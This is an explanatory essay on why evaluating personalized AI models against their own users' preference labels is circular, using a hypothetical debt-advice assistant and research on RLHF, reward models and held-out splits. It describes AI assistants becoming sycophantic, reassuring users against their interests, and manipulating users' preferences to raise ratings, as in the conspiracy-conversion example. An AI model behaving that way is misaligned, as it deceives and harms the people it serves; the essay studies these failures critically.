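# Circular evaluation of personalized AI models, and how to avoid it

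## How a personalized model comes to be graded by its own training signal

A personalized model is a language model whose outputs depend on who is using it. Developers make one by training it on the judgements of a particular person or group, or by putting information about them in its prompt. The natural way to check the result is to collect more judgements from the same people and see how often the model agrees. This check is circular to the extent that the new judgements contain the same errors as the ones used for training. A model can do well on it whether it has learned what helps people or what they wrongly think helps them.

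A hypothetical debt-advice service fits an assistant to 200 of its clients, each of whom has rated 50 pairs of answers to questions about their debts. The assistant then predicts the clients' ratings of new answers quite accurately. Its advice could still be good or bad, because of how people rate answers and how developers turn those ratings into a model.

### From a rating to a model

A preference label records the judgement of a person, called an annotator, that one response is better than another, or their rating of a single response. PRISM is one of the few public datasets that record who gave each label. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, for PRISM, 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote their own prompts, read responses from up to four language models, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers hid the underlying scores, which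 ran from 1 to 100, so that the numbers would not anchor the ratings. The annotators had read the responses but had not yet used them for anything. Two responses to the same prompt with different scores form a pair, in which the higher-scoring response is labelled preferred and the other rejected.

Developers then have two main routes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the subject of an introductory book by Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they first train a reward model, which gives each response a number r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties differences in reward to choices:

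P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance of preferring either response, and a gap of 1 means about a 73% chance of preferring the one with the higher reward. Once the rewards fit the labels, developers train the language model to produce high-reward responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model to widen the gap in probability between preferred and rejected responses, relative to the starting model.

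Training on everyone's labels at once, without identifying who gave each label, produces a pooled model. The starting model, which has received no labels or information from the people studied, is the generic model. Neither model is personalized, and both are used later as points of comparison.

Developers personalize a model by adding something that represents the user, such as a vector (a list of numbers) that training adjusts separately for each person. Kirk and colleagues used ten artificial tokens per user, which the system adds to the start of every prompt. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, put the vector in the reward model instead, so that a user's reward is the sum of a part common to all users and a part specific to that user.

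The alternative to a vector is a profile in words. Kirk and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o condense each participant's demographics, stated preferences and past ratings into a short description. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) presents a method that turns a user's earlier interactions into such a profile, which is used to prompt a reward model. Profiles are easy to produce and read, but *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that fitting a long history into a prompt loses detail. The model learns about the person from that person's labels, unless the profile holds only demographics or the user's self-description.

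### The usual test

Researchers typically report pairwise accuracy, which *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) defines as the share of pairs for which the model gives the chosen response a higher reward than the rejected one. Random guessing would score 50% on average. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses a common set-up that splits each user's pairs into two sets. The model infers the user's preferences from one set and computes rewards for the other.

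Personalizing a reward model can improve its accuracy very little. Eldagla and colleagues took 200 users from Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries, and tested on pairs kept out of training. An off-the-shelf reward model that had learned nothing about these users agreed with 64% of their choices. Fitting to their labels raised this to 67%, but the gain came from the part of the reward common to everyone. Deleting the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

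The 64% and 94% figures both measure how well a model predicts labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) calls a label "a situated record of comparative judgment" rather than a direct measurement of quality. How strongly accurate predictions of these labels suggest that a model serves its users well depends on what the test has in common with the training.

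### Four kinds of dependence

The most basic overlap occurs when the same labels are used for training and testing. A model can memorize its training pairs, and a test on those pairs then measures memory. When Eldagla and colleagues reran LoRe, an earlier method for personalizing reward models, it scored 99.5% on the pairs it had trained on and 61% on held-out pairs, worse than the off-the-shelf model. Researchers know to avoid this, but profiles make it easy to do by accident. If the developers of the debt assistant have a summarizer write a client's profile from all 50 of the client's ratings and then test on some of those 50, the prompt already contains the answers.

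Fresh test labels may still come from the same people who supplied the training labels. If one client always favours answers that blame the lender, that habit will be in both sets of labels, and a model that has learned it will get credit for it. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that it will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because people with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it, while an independent annotator might not hold the belief. The conjecture is plausible, but the paper does not test it. If it is right, personalization may be especially exposed, since most users of a personalized product would judge answers to their own prompts, as PRISM's participants did.

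New annotators do not remove the problem if they have the same leanings as the source of the training labels. For example, another 200 clients of the debt-advice service could be as worried as the original 200 and as glad to hear that things will be fine. The problem can also arise with an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares responses in place of a person, because it can easily be related to the system it is grading.

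*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* gives a deliberately absurd example of this circularity. If the relevant documents for a search are defined as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method, then BM25 earns a perfect score. The paper accepts that building an LLM judge into a system often improves it, as human assessors confirm, but argues against using the same judge to evaluate the system afterwards.

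Personalization benchmarks come close to this arrangement. One of the three in *Using Context Is Not Enough* creates its users by combining existing reward models in different proportions, so a reward model tested on it is predicting the output of other reward models. In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Gemini-3-Flash wrote both answers in every pair, one to satisfy a list of things the particular user cared about and the other to avoid them. Gemini-3-Flash also ranked first in all three subject areas among the 22 reward models and LLM judges tested, with a best score of 75.94%. The ranking alone doesn't show whether it had an advantage from writing the answers or was simply the best judge tested. The second explanation is possible because human annotators had checked the pairs and the paper reports analyses ruling out shortcuts based on style. Training a reward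 model on human ratings doesn't guarantee a faithful substitute for human judgment either. The reward models trained this way in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings.

The last dependence, on when answers are judged, is the hardest to notice because nearly every preference dataset has it. Annotators judge an answer right after reading it. At that point the debt-advice client has not yet phoned the lender or missed a payment, so the consequences of the advice cannot influence the label.

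People may prefer a personalized adviser that guides them less well. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) asked participants to play investors with assigned needs, discuss four shares with an LLM adviser, and rank the shares. An expert had already scored each share against those needs. In one comparison, 31 participants used two personalized advisers, one prompted to be extroverted and the other conscientious. They were more willing to use the extroverted one (5.46 against 4.89 on a seven-point scale), but the rankings they made with it matched the expert's less well (a rank correlation of 0.12 against 0.26). With so few participants, the difference in guidance is only suggestive, and the expert's scores were not based on how the shares later performed. A separate group of 29 showed a similar gap between ratings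 and guidance. Adding the investor's needs to the prompt raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.31, but participants rated the two advisers about the same.

People can also rate advice highly when it has no effect on their decisions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that the AI advisers were more sycophantic than the human ones, and that people's final donation decisions were the same whether they got advice from an AI, a human, or no one.

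### What a label is made of

A simple decomposition makes it possible to say which errors a given test can catch. When an annotator compares response A with response B,

labelled difference = difference in real value + shared bias + personal bias + momentary noise

with every term in points in favour of A. Real value refers to the person's interest: what is in fact good for them, as opposed to what they label as better at the moment of rating. Shared bias is a tendency common to a group's members to prefer responses that do not serve them better, such as longer or more flattering ones. Personal bias is the same sort of error when it is peculiar to one annotator, like the client who enjoys seeing lenders blamed. Noise is whatever would have come out differently if the same person had rated the same pair an hour later.

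PRISM-X gives a rough sense of the size of two of these terms. Kirk and colleagues had 530 of the original participants both rate and rank four models in the same sitting. A participant's ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time, which is a good deal of noise. Participants also shared a taste for longer and more sycophantic responses. Each extra 100 characters in an opening response multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. With length held constant, each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with a preference rating 2.25 points higher out of 100.

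These tastes may or may not be biases. A longer answer may contain more useful information, and the strongest predictor was specificity, which most people would consider a virtue. The regression shows that people reward flattery, but the judgement that flattery does them no good comes from outside the ratings.

Noise averages out over many labels, and personal bias averages out over many people if their biases point in different directions, but shared bias does not average out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that strain from annotation work may cause shared bias, and they calculate its effect. The same arithmetic applies to any shared bias. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from people in a state that makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain response. The overall chance of choosing it rises by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, from 0.50 to 0.53, and stays there however many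 labels are collected.

Training can turn a three-point shift into a much larger one. In Bradley–Terry terms, three points is a reward gap of about 0.12. Training against the reward multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Shapira and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in public reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, and compared average rewards. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and correction did on the rest. When they picked the highest-reward response from a growing number of candidates, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and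 less sycophantic on the others.

In the debt-advice example, a client who has fallen behind asks how serious the situation is. Of two possible answers, one reassuring and one frank, the reassuring one has 1 point less real value. Shared bias adds 2 points to its rating, because people under financial stress like to hear that they are all right. Personal bias and noise roughly cancel across 200 clients, so on average they rate the worse answer about 1 point higher (−1 + 2 = +1), and the assistant learns to give it.

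Held-out labels from the same clients favor the reassuring answer by 1 point, which matches the assistant's output. Testing with new clients doesn't fix the problem, because they share the same bias. If a point on this scale equals one unit of Bradley–Terry reward, about 73% of them will prefer the assistant's answer, and only 27% will prefer the frank answer a better assistant would give. The test therefore ranks the two assistants in the wrong order, and a larger sample only increases confidence in that ranking.

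No analysis of the labels alone can reveal this error, because the labels would be exactly the same if the reassuring answer really were 1 point better and clients had no shared bias. The split that Eldagla and colleagues make has the same limit, since their common part includes both what is good for everyone and what everyone wrongly likes. Holding out prompts or people addresses other terms in the sum. Finding this error requires measuring what happened to clients after they acted on the advice.

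Circular evaluation is not a problem when only taste is at stake. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* points out that if one user wants formal answers and another wants casual ones, a pooled reward model averages the two and suits neither. In this case, real value is whatever the person prefers, so there is no separate standard from which shared bias could lead the model away. Matching the labels is a good goal, and noise is the only obstacle. A debt-advice client who likes short paragraphs and a friendly tone should get them, and that client's ratings are the right evidence of whether the assistant has provided them.

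The difficulty is that one label covers both the tone and the content of an answer. When Takayanagi and colleagues changed only the personality in the prompt, the advice changed too. The extroverted adviser emphasized the benefits of investments and passed over serious drawbacks.

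## Deciding what would count as serving the group

An evaluator who calls the frank answer better than the one clients prefer needs a standard that does not come from the clients' ratings. The evaluator must choose this standard before measuring anything and be able to defend it to the clients.

The four main candidates are what people choose in the moment, what they say they want after some thought, how they judge the advice in hindsight, and whether they reach an outcome they named in advance. Each is only evidence about the person's interest, and each can mislead in its own way.

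### Four kinds of evidence

Choices made in the moment, such as preference labels, clicks and time spent, are easy to collect in large numbers. They record how a person reacts to an actual answer, without relying on anyone else's idea of what is good for that person. But people can like things they later wish they had avoided. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at conversations with the assistant Claude on which users had left feedback. They flagged those with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, for instance by confirming a false belief or taking over a personal decision. Users gave these a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. In a separate analysis, some users who had sent messages drafted by the assistant regretted it afterwards ("it wasn't me"). A high rating for a flagged conversation does not prove that the user made a mistake, since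 Sharma and colleagues allow that it could reflect a robust desire to defer.

Asking people what they want on reflection lets them correct their impulses. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When participants assembled a news feed for an imaginary person, they chose better sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. The researchers deliberately excluded people who showed no such gap, so the study doesn't measure how common the gap is.

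Reflection partly creates the preferences it is supposed to reveal. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which prompting people to think about trade-offs made their stated preferences more stable, but it also says that people form preferences about new situations while reflecting. If so, the interviewer's choice of questions will affect the answers.

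Stated wishes can also be too vague to use. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, whose participants had said how much various qualities mattered to them before they talked to any model. Helpfulness and factuality both averaged about 89 out of 100, but the makers of almost any assistant would probably claim both. Participants who gave a quality higher priority did favour models that other people saw as strong on it, but they did not favour responses that scored higher on a text measure of the same quality. Concrete requests were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. An evaluator using stated wishes should therefore ask about something specific.

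The advantage of hindsight is that the person knows what happened. In a simulated shopping task in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), two assistants got nearly equal immediate ratings (3.74 and 3.69 out of 5) but scored 2.65 and 3.71 once buyers learned whether their purchase met their requirements. But *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people may regret what pleased them and later endorse what felt burdensome, so the verdict always depends on when the evaluation takes place. Luck can also affect the verdict, since a debt-advice client with an unusually generous lender may be grateful for terrible advice.

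The remaining option is to name outcomes in advance. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest several, including reduced regret, sustained progress toward goals and more accurate beliefs. Some such outcomes can be checked without asking anyone for a rating, so a pleasant tone can't inflate them directly. But people may name what is easy to count and leave out much of what they care about, or they may learn something along the way and no longer want what they named.

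### An impulsive self and a reflective self

More data on behaviour would not make these choices unnecessary, even for a company that only wants its users to be happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show why in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, using the example of a guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away.

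In their mathematical model, a user of an online platform goes through a stream of items, such as videos. The user has a reflective self, which plans ahead, and an impulsive self, which only reacts to the current item. Four quantities matter:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing, which each item costs them.
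- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session then has two parts: the stretch the reflective self wanted, and an overrun that lasts as long as the impulsive self stays hooked. If the user visits at all, the averages are

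items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the reflective self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The overrun is added in the first line and subtracted in the second. Suppose v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.5 and p = 0. The user consumes 2 items on average and gets a net value of 4. Now the platform changes its content and the average session grows to 3 items. The net value has risen to 6 if the new content holds the user's real interest for longer (q = 2/3), but has fallen to 3 if the content is more moreish (p = 0.5), and the platform sees the same 3 items in both cases.

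Raising p further lengthens sessions until, at p = 0.8, the user consumes 6 items and gets a net value of zero. Beyond that point, the reflective self foresees the overrun and stays away. A platform that tracks session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit.

Engagement is a good guide in this model when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Audits of engagement-based ranking provide some evidence on whether real platforms meet those conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest asking users how much time they wanted to spend and comparing that with the time they actually spent. The difference would help to estimate p, but it would be a poor target because someone who never visits has no time there to regret.

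The problem carries over to preference labels, although the model is about media consumption and an annotator who compares two answers has at least stopped to compare them. A client's relief at being told that things will be fine can raise a rating just as moreishness lengthens a session, and the evaluator sees only the total. Kleinberg and colleagues also *choose* to treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. That choice is reasonable for potato chips, but no behavioural data could show that it is correct.

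### Preferences as evidence

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to making preferences the target of alignment at all. It argues that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often on the spot and for a particular context, so a preference can be a poor summary of what someone cares about.

They then look at what annotators are asked, which is typically how well a response follows the instructions. Annotators who answer this are judging how good the response is as a response of that kind. That differs both from what would be best for the annotator and from what the annotator thinks is best considering everyone's interests. In their example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, which is some evidence about users' enjoyment but very little about whether the model should generate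 them.

Preferences also adapt to circumstances, including bad ones. A client who has been in debt for ten years may have stopped wanting to get out of it, and an assistant that matches this client's preferences perfectly will leave the client in debt.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that labels are information about the target, which should be a standard that suits the system's role and that the people affected have agreed on. For a general assistant, they sketch a standard based on a good human assistant, who admits uncertainty about what the person wants, does not pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, and puts the person's deeper values ahead of a passing request. They still accept preference matching for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade off their values against each other.

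These objections can be partly answered by using the preferences people *would* have if they were better informed. This helps considerably with debt advice, because much of the error in the client's rating comes from misjudging how serious the arrears are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as a partial solution. Such preferences work when people change their minds by learning facts, but not when their values change, because neither the old nor the new values are then better informed. The role-based standard is also incomplete, because somebody still has to write it down, and the paper leaves its content for society to decide.

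### When the assistant changes what people want

Changing values are a particular problem for evaluation when the assistant caused the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about health works better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice would then end up eating badly and be truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request.

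Carroll and colleagues formalize this by letting the reward for an action depend on the person's state of mind, which the action can change. In their simplest case, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. His ratings add up to −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings at the time of each exposure will convert him if it has three or more steps. The original Bob would want the system never to do this, even if he became a believer, and the converted Bob would want it always to do so, even if he stopped believing, so no course of action is best by both sets of preferences.

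Giving priority to a person's earlier preferences can serve them badly, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. With encouragement from his assistant he becomes one, and finds that he hates it. An assistant that followed his earlier preferences would keep him writing poetry indefinitely. The mathematics doesn't show whether an assistant's influence is welcome, because Bob's story can be retold with the same numbers in a way that makes the influence look welcome.

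Over several weeks, the debt assistant might teach clients to feel relaxed about missed payments. Their ratings would then be high both at the time and in hindsight, so the hindsight standard would fail completely. The assistant might instead teach clients to care about interest rates, so that they come to value frank answers they once disliked. Both would change clients' preferences, but only the first change would be objectionable.

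Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in every one. Judging by final preferences leaves the system free to manipulate them. Judging by initial preferences, which is roughly what naming an outcome in advance does, can lock people into views they would have outgrown. The most cautious objective requires the system to do at least as well as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. This often rules out everything except doing nothing, so the objective is frustrating as a design principle, but it is more useful for choosing what to measure. By this standard, a good outcome is one that clients would be glad of whether or not the assistant had changed their outlook, and getting out of default on terms they can afford comes close to that.

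### The charge of paternalism

The clients prefer the reassuring answer, and one could object that an evaluator has no clear right to call that preference a bias. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when a system may resist what users say they want for the sake of their flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own judgement for theirs risks disempowering them, however well intended. There is also a methodological worry that an evaluator who is free to dismiss any rating as biased can get any result.

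Some replies concern how the assistant should behave. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) would hold assistants, or the companies behind them, to a fiduciary duty to put the user's best interests first. It answers the worry about autonomy by comparing the assistant to an adviser who offers guidance and leaves the decision to the user. Anderson and colleagues want an opt-in mode aimed at long-term well-being, with stated objectives, reasons for any pushback, and a right for users to overrule it. These limits are sensible, but they don't give an evaluator a way to score an assistant.

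For scoring, it is better to let the group choose which outcome to measure before anyone knows the results. If the assistant then does badly, it has failed at something the clients asked for, whatever the evaluator thinks of their taste. Choosing in advance also prevents the developer from picking whichever outcome makes the assistant look good. If the clients choose before they receive any advice, the assistant can't influence their choice either.

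I don't think the objection is fully answered, if only because someone has to write the options that clients choose from. Clients may also change their minds, as Derek did. If they were dropped from the count, an assistant could improve its score by talking people out of their goals. It is safer to count them and report separately how many changed their minds and why.

### Who speaks for the group

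Letting the group choose is difficult when its members disagree. Some debt-advice clients will want a repayment plan, while others mostly want the lender to stop calling. A majority vote would override the minority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives, such as giving more weight to the people with the most to lose, or giving a veto to those whose claims the majority would otherwise ignore. They also note that where a system has little effect on outsiders, people who disagree can have separate systems.

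A personalized assistant makes that last option easy. Each client could name a goal, and the score would be the share of clients who reached their own. This respects disagreement but makes results hard to compare, because a client who wants fewer phone calls has an easier goal than one who wants to get out of default. A common outcome allows a fair comparison between two assistants but fits some clients badly. A workable compromise is to report a common outcome as the main result, with individual goals next to it. Neither measure protects people outside the group, such as a partner who is jointly liable for the debt, so harm to them needs a separate limit.

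An unrepresentative panel is harder to notice than disagreement within it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a model trained on their labels will almost certainly cause harm. The same problem can arise when people vote on outcomes. The 200 clients in the debt example rated dozens of answers, which takes time and some calm, so the group probably leaves out clients who work two jobs or are too frightened to open their post. If the same 200 choose the outcome, even a unanimous choice is not evidence of what the missing clients would want. The evaluator should draw the panel from everyone the service advises, including people who dropped out, or else claim only that the assistant serves clients like those who took part.

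Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that where real agreement is unavailable, designers could use the norms people *would* agree to. That may sometimes be unavoidable, but it returns the decision to whoever imagines what people would agree to, which is what the paternalism objection was about.

### The standard for the debt assistant

In the invented example, the service asks a panel of its clients to choose an outcome before the assistant advises any of them. They choose having a repayment plan in force after 90 days. The lender's records can confirm this outcome, so it does not depend on how clients feel about the assistant, and a plan the client isn't following will probably have failed by then.

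A few clients would be better off with formal insolvency than with any repayment plan, but under this measure they will count as failures even if the assistant rightly tells them so. A client who skips meals to keep up the payments will also be counted as a success. The service can record both kinds of case alongside the main result, and can keep using ratings to judge tone. The content of the assistant's advice serves this group to the extent that it leaves more clients with a repayment plan in force after 90 days.

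## Holding out prompts, occasions and people

The debt-advice service has to wait 90 days to find out how many clients have a repayment plan in force. It already has 10,000 preference labels from its clients, and the easiest test is to train the assistant on some of them and score it on the rest. The score's value as evidence depends on which errors can occur in both the training labels and the held-out labels.

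### What each split removes

The simplest method assigns labels to training or testing at random. A model then gets no credit for memorizing noise, because if a client pressed the wrong button once during training, that mistake will not recur in the test labels. The model still gets credit for reproducing personal bias and shared bias.

Some noise also remains if the labels are not independent. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* builds a benchmark from PRISM by forming every possible pair from the responses a participant rated at each turn, so four responses give six pairs. If the participant carelessly rates one response too high, the error affects three pairs, and a random split will often put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. A model that has seen A beat B and B beat C in training can also infer the answer to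 a test pair of A and C. After filtering, the median PRISM participant in this benchmark has 22 pairs but only 14 distinct prompts.

Holding out whole prompts, with all the answers to them, closes both leaks. The developers have to do this for all clients at once. Many clients will ask whether bailiffs can come in while they are out, and if one client's verdict on a pair of answers is in the training data, another client's verdict on the same pair doesn't test the model on new material. Rewordings of a question should count as the same prompt. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) follows this rule for one of its datasets, where none of the 1,000 test prompts appears in any user's training data. A good score on new prompts shows that the model has learned something general about how people rate, though that could still be a bias, personal or shared.

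Noise can also last longer than one prompt. A client who has just had a call from a lender may rate every soothing answer highly that afternoon. If that afternoon's labels are split between training and test, an assistant that has learned the client's mood will seem to have learned the client's preferences. Holding out later occasions keeps this noise out of the test, provided the mood has passed. The SynthesizeMe benchmark sorts each user's conversations by time and tests on the last 30%, but conversations a few minutes apart hardly count as separate occasions. PRISM-X brought participants back after two years, which is a much stricter separation. But if accuracy falls over a long gap, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model had fitted a mood or the person has changed.

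Holding out whole annotators keeps a model from getting credit for what it learned about particular people, including their personal bias. This is enough for a pooled model, but a personalized model also has to adapt to each new person, usually using a few of that person's labels. The developers must keep these adaptation labels separate from the scoring labels, or they will again be testing the model on its training data.

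Adapting the assistant to a new person reintroduces that person's bias, even when the adaptation labels are separate from the scoring labels. The assistant can learn the bias from the adaptation labels, and it will score higher for reproducing it because the scoring labels share it. For a personalized model, this split therefore measures how well the method learns to predict a new person's labels, including their bias.

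New annotators often come from the same pool as the old ones. If all of them answered a call for volunteers on the service's website, personal biases that would cancel out across the whole clientele might not cancel out among volunteers. Recruiting the test annotators separately, for instance by telephoning clients picked at random from the case files, removes the effect of who signed up.

None of these splits removes shared bias, so an assistant that has learned to reassure people who should be worried can pass all of them.

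### Leaks through profiles, settings and public data

Information from the test can reach the model even when the split looks sound. A written profile can leak both the labels it summarizes and any labels used to choose between drafts. The SynthesizeMe method has a language model explain a user's past choices, tries ten sets of explanations, and keeps the set that best predicts some further labels from the same user. Those further labels have then helped shape the profile, so they can't be used to test it. The benchmark therefore uses the first 50% of each user's conversations to write the profile, the next 20% to choose between versions, and the rest for scoring. The debt-advice service would need to take the same care with any summary in a client's file. A summary written in June should not be used to predict labels from May, because it may already contain information from them.

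Choosing settings can also leak information, because developers fit the model slightly to the test clients each time they pick the prompt wording or number of training passes that scores best on them. If twenty versions are equally good and their scores differ only by independent chance, with a standard error of 1 point, the top scorer will look almost 2 points better than it is, on average. SynthesizeMe avoids this by tuning on separate validation users, with 40% of users assigned to training, 10% to validation and 50% to testing.

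A language model may also have been trained on public test data. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, adding a SynthesizeMe profile lowered the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Pro from 68.1% to 66.4%, although profiles helped most other models. The researchers think it plausible, though they have no direct evidence, that recent Gemini models had been tuned on this data, which could explain Gemini's high accuracy without a profile. Unpublished labels, such as the debt-advice service's own, avoid the problem.

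### The noise ceiling

People contradict themselves, so even a perfect predictor of their preferences would disagree with some of their labels. The highest agreement it could reach is called the noise ceiling. Evaluators can estimate the ceiling by showing people some pairs twice.

Suppose the clients in the invented example repeat their own choice 80% of the time. Assume that a client has a stable preference in every pair, and that each label matches it with probability q. Assume too that errors are independent and symmetric: a slip the first time doesn't make a slip the second time more likely, and slips are equally common in both directions. The two labels agree if both match the stable preference or both miss it, so

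q² + (1 − q)² = 0.80

q = (1 + √0.6) / 2 ≈ 0.89

The equation's other solution, 0.11, would mean that clients usually choose the answer they like less. A perfect predictor would therefore agree with about 89% of labels.

The assistant agrees with 93% of the labels it trained on, which is above the ceiling, so it must have fitted some of the noise. It agrees with 82% of the same clients' labels on new questions and 74% of the labels from new clients.

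These scores understate how well the assistant knows the clients' stable preferences. If it predicts the stable preference with probability s, and its mistakes are unrelated to the clients' slips, then

agreement with labels = sq + (1 − s)(1 − q)

An agreement of 82% gives s ≈ 0.91, and 74% gives s ≈ 0.81. The drop suggests that part of the first score came from knowing these particular clients. Some of that knowledge is useful, such as who likes short paragraphs, and some may be personal bias. The new clients also supplied fewer labels for the assistant to learn from, which could explain the drop too.

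The 89% ceiling is an upper estimate because it assumes that slips are equally likely on every pair. If clients were instead perfectly consistent on 60% of pairs and chose at random on the other 40%, they would also repeat themselves 80% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), but a model could agree with them at most 80% of the time. A repeat rate of 80% is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 80% to 89%. In the example, the 82% agreement on new questions rules out a ceiling below 82%, apart from sampling error. Clients who remember their first answer and repeat it will make the ceiling look higher than it is.

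Few preference datasets contain the repeated labels this calculation needs. The agreement between ratings and rankings in PRISM-X can't replace them, because rating and ranking are different tasks. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that human consistency probably does not exceed 0.9, based on the reliability that psychologists look for in questionnaires, but that is not a repeat rate either. Planning for repeats from the start would be better. If each of the 200 clients rated five pairs a second time, the service would have 1,000 repeats.

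The repeats should resemble the test pairs, because people are less consistent when two answers are nearly alike. The SynthesizeMe benchmark keeps only pairs on which five LLM judges did not all agree. This probably lowers the ceiling on scores, so 64% there may be better than it looks.

### How published methods are tested on new people

Researchers can claim that a method works for new users without testing it on any. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train an encoder that turns a few of a user's labels into a vector, so the model can adapt to a new user without retraining. Their language experiments use two or four simulated users, each with a fixed rule, such as always preferring the more helpful answer or always the more honest one. With two of these users, the method correctly predicted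 75% of choices, compared with 50% for a pooled model. The researchers had removed the pairs on which both users agreed, which left little for the pooled model to learn.

To imitate newcomers, Poddar and colleagues flipped some of the labels given to the encoder. Their method still beat the earlier ones when a quarter of the labels were flipped, but it did no better than the pooled model when half were. Random flips imitate noise reasonably well, but a real newcomer may have consistent tastes that no training user shared.

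Bose and colleagues test on actual people. Their method, LoRe, learns a small set of reward functions R₁ to R_B that serve everyone and gives each user u a personal mix of them:

reward for u = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_B R_B

For a new user, the functions stay fixed and the method fits only the weights w. The researchers randomly divided 1,286 PRISM participants into two equal groups. They trained the model on half of the first group's interactions, fitted weights for the second group on half of that group's interactions, and scored both groups on the remaining interactions. Cai, Li and colleagues ran almost the same test a year later in *One Adapts to Any* (2026). Both teams averaged their results over 20 random divisions, and the table gives the percentage of choices predicted. "Known" users are those whose labels helped to train the model.

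| Method | 2025, known users | 2025, new users | 2026, known users | 2026, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 64.0 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 64.2 |
| Variational preference learning | 64.6 | 58.2 | 64.6 | 64.0 |
| PAL | 70.8 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 61.4 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 71.0 | 63.0 | 63.1 |

The 2025 results show why the split between known and new users matters. PAL, which describes each user as a blend of a few typical users, nearly ties with LoRe on known users but is 12 points behind on new ones. An overall score would hide this gap. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* defines its overall score as the average of the results for known and new users. By that measure, PAL beats the pooled model in the 2025 results (64.9 against 62.5), even though it does worse than the pooled model on new users.

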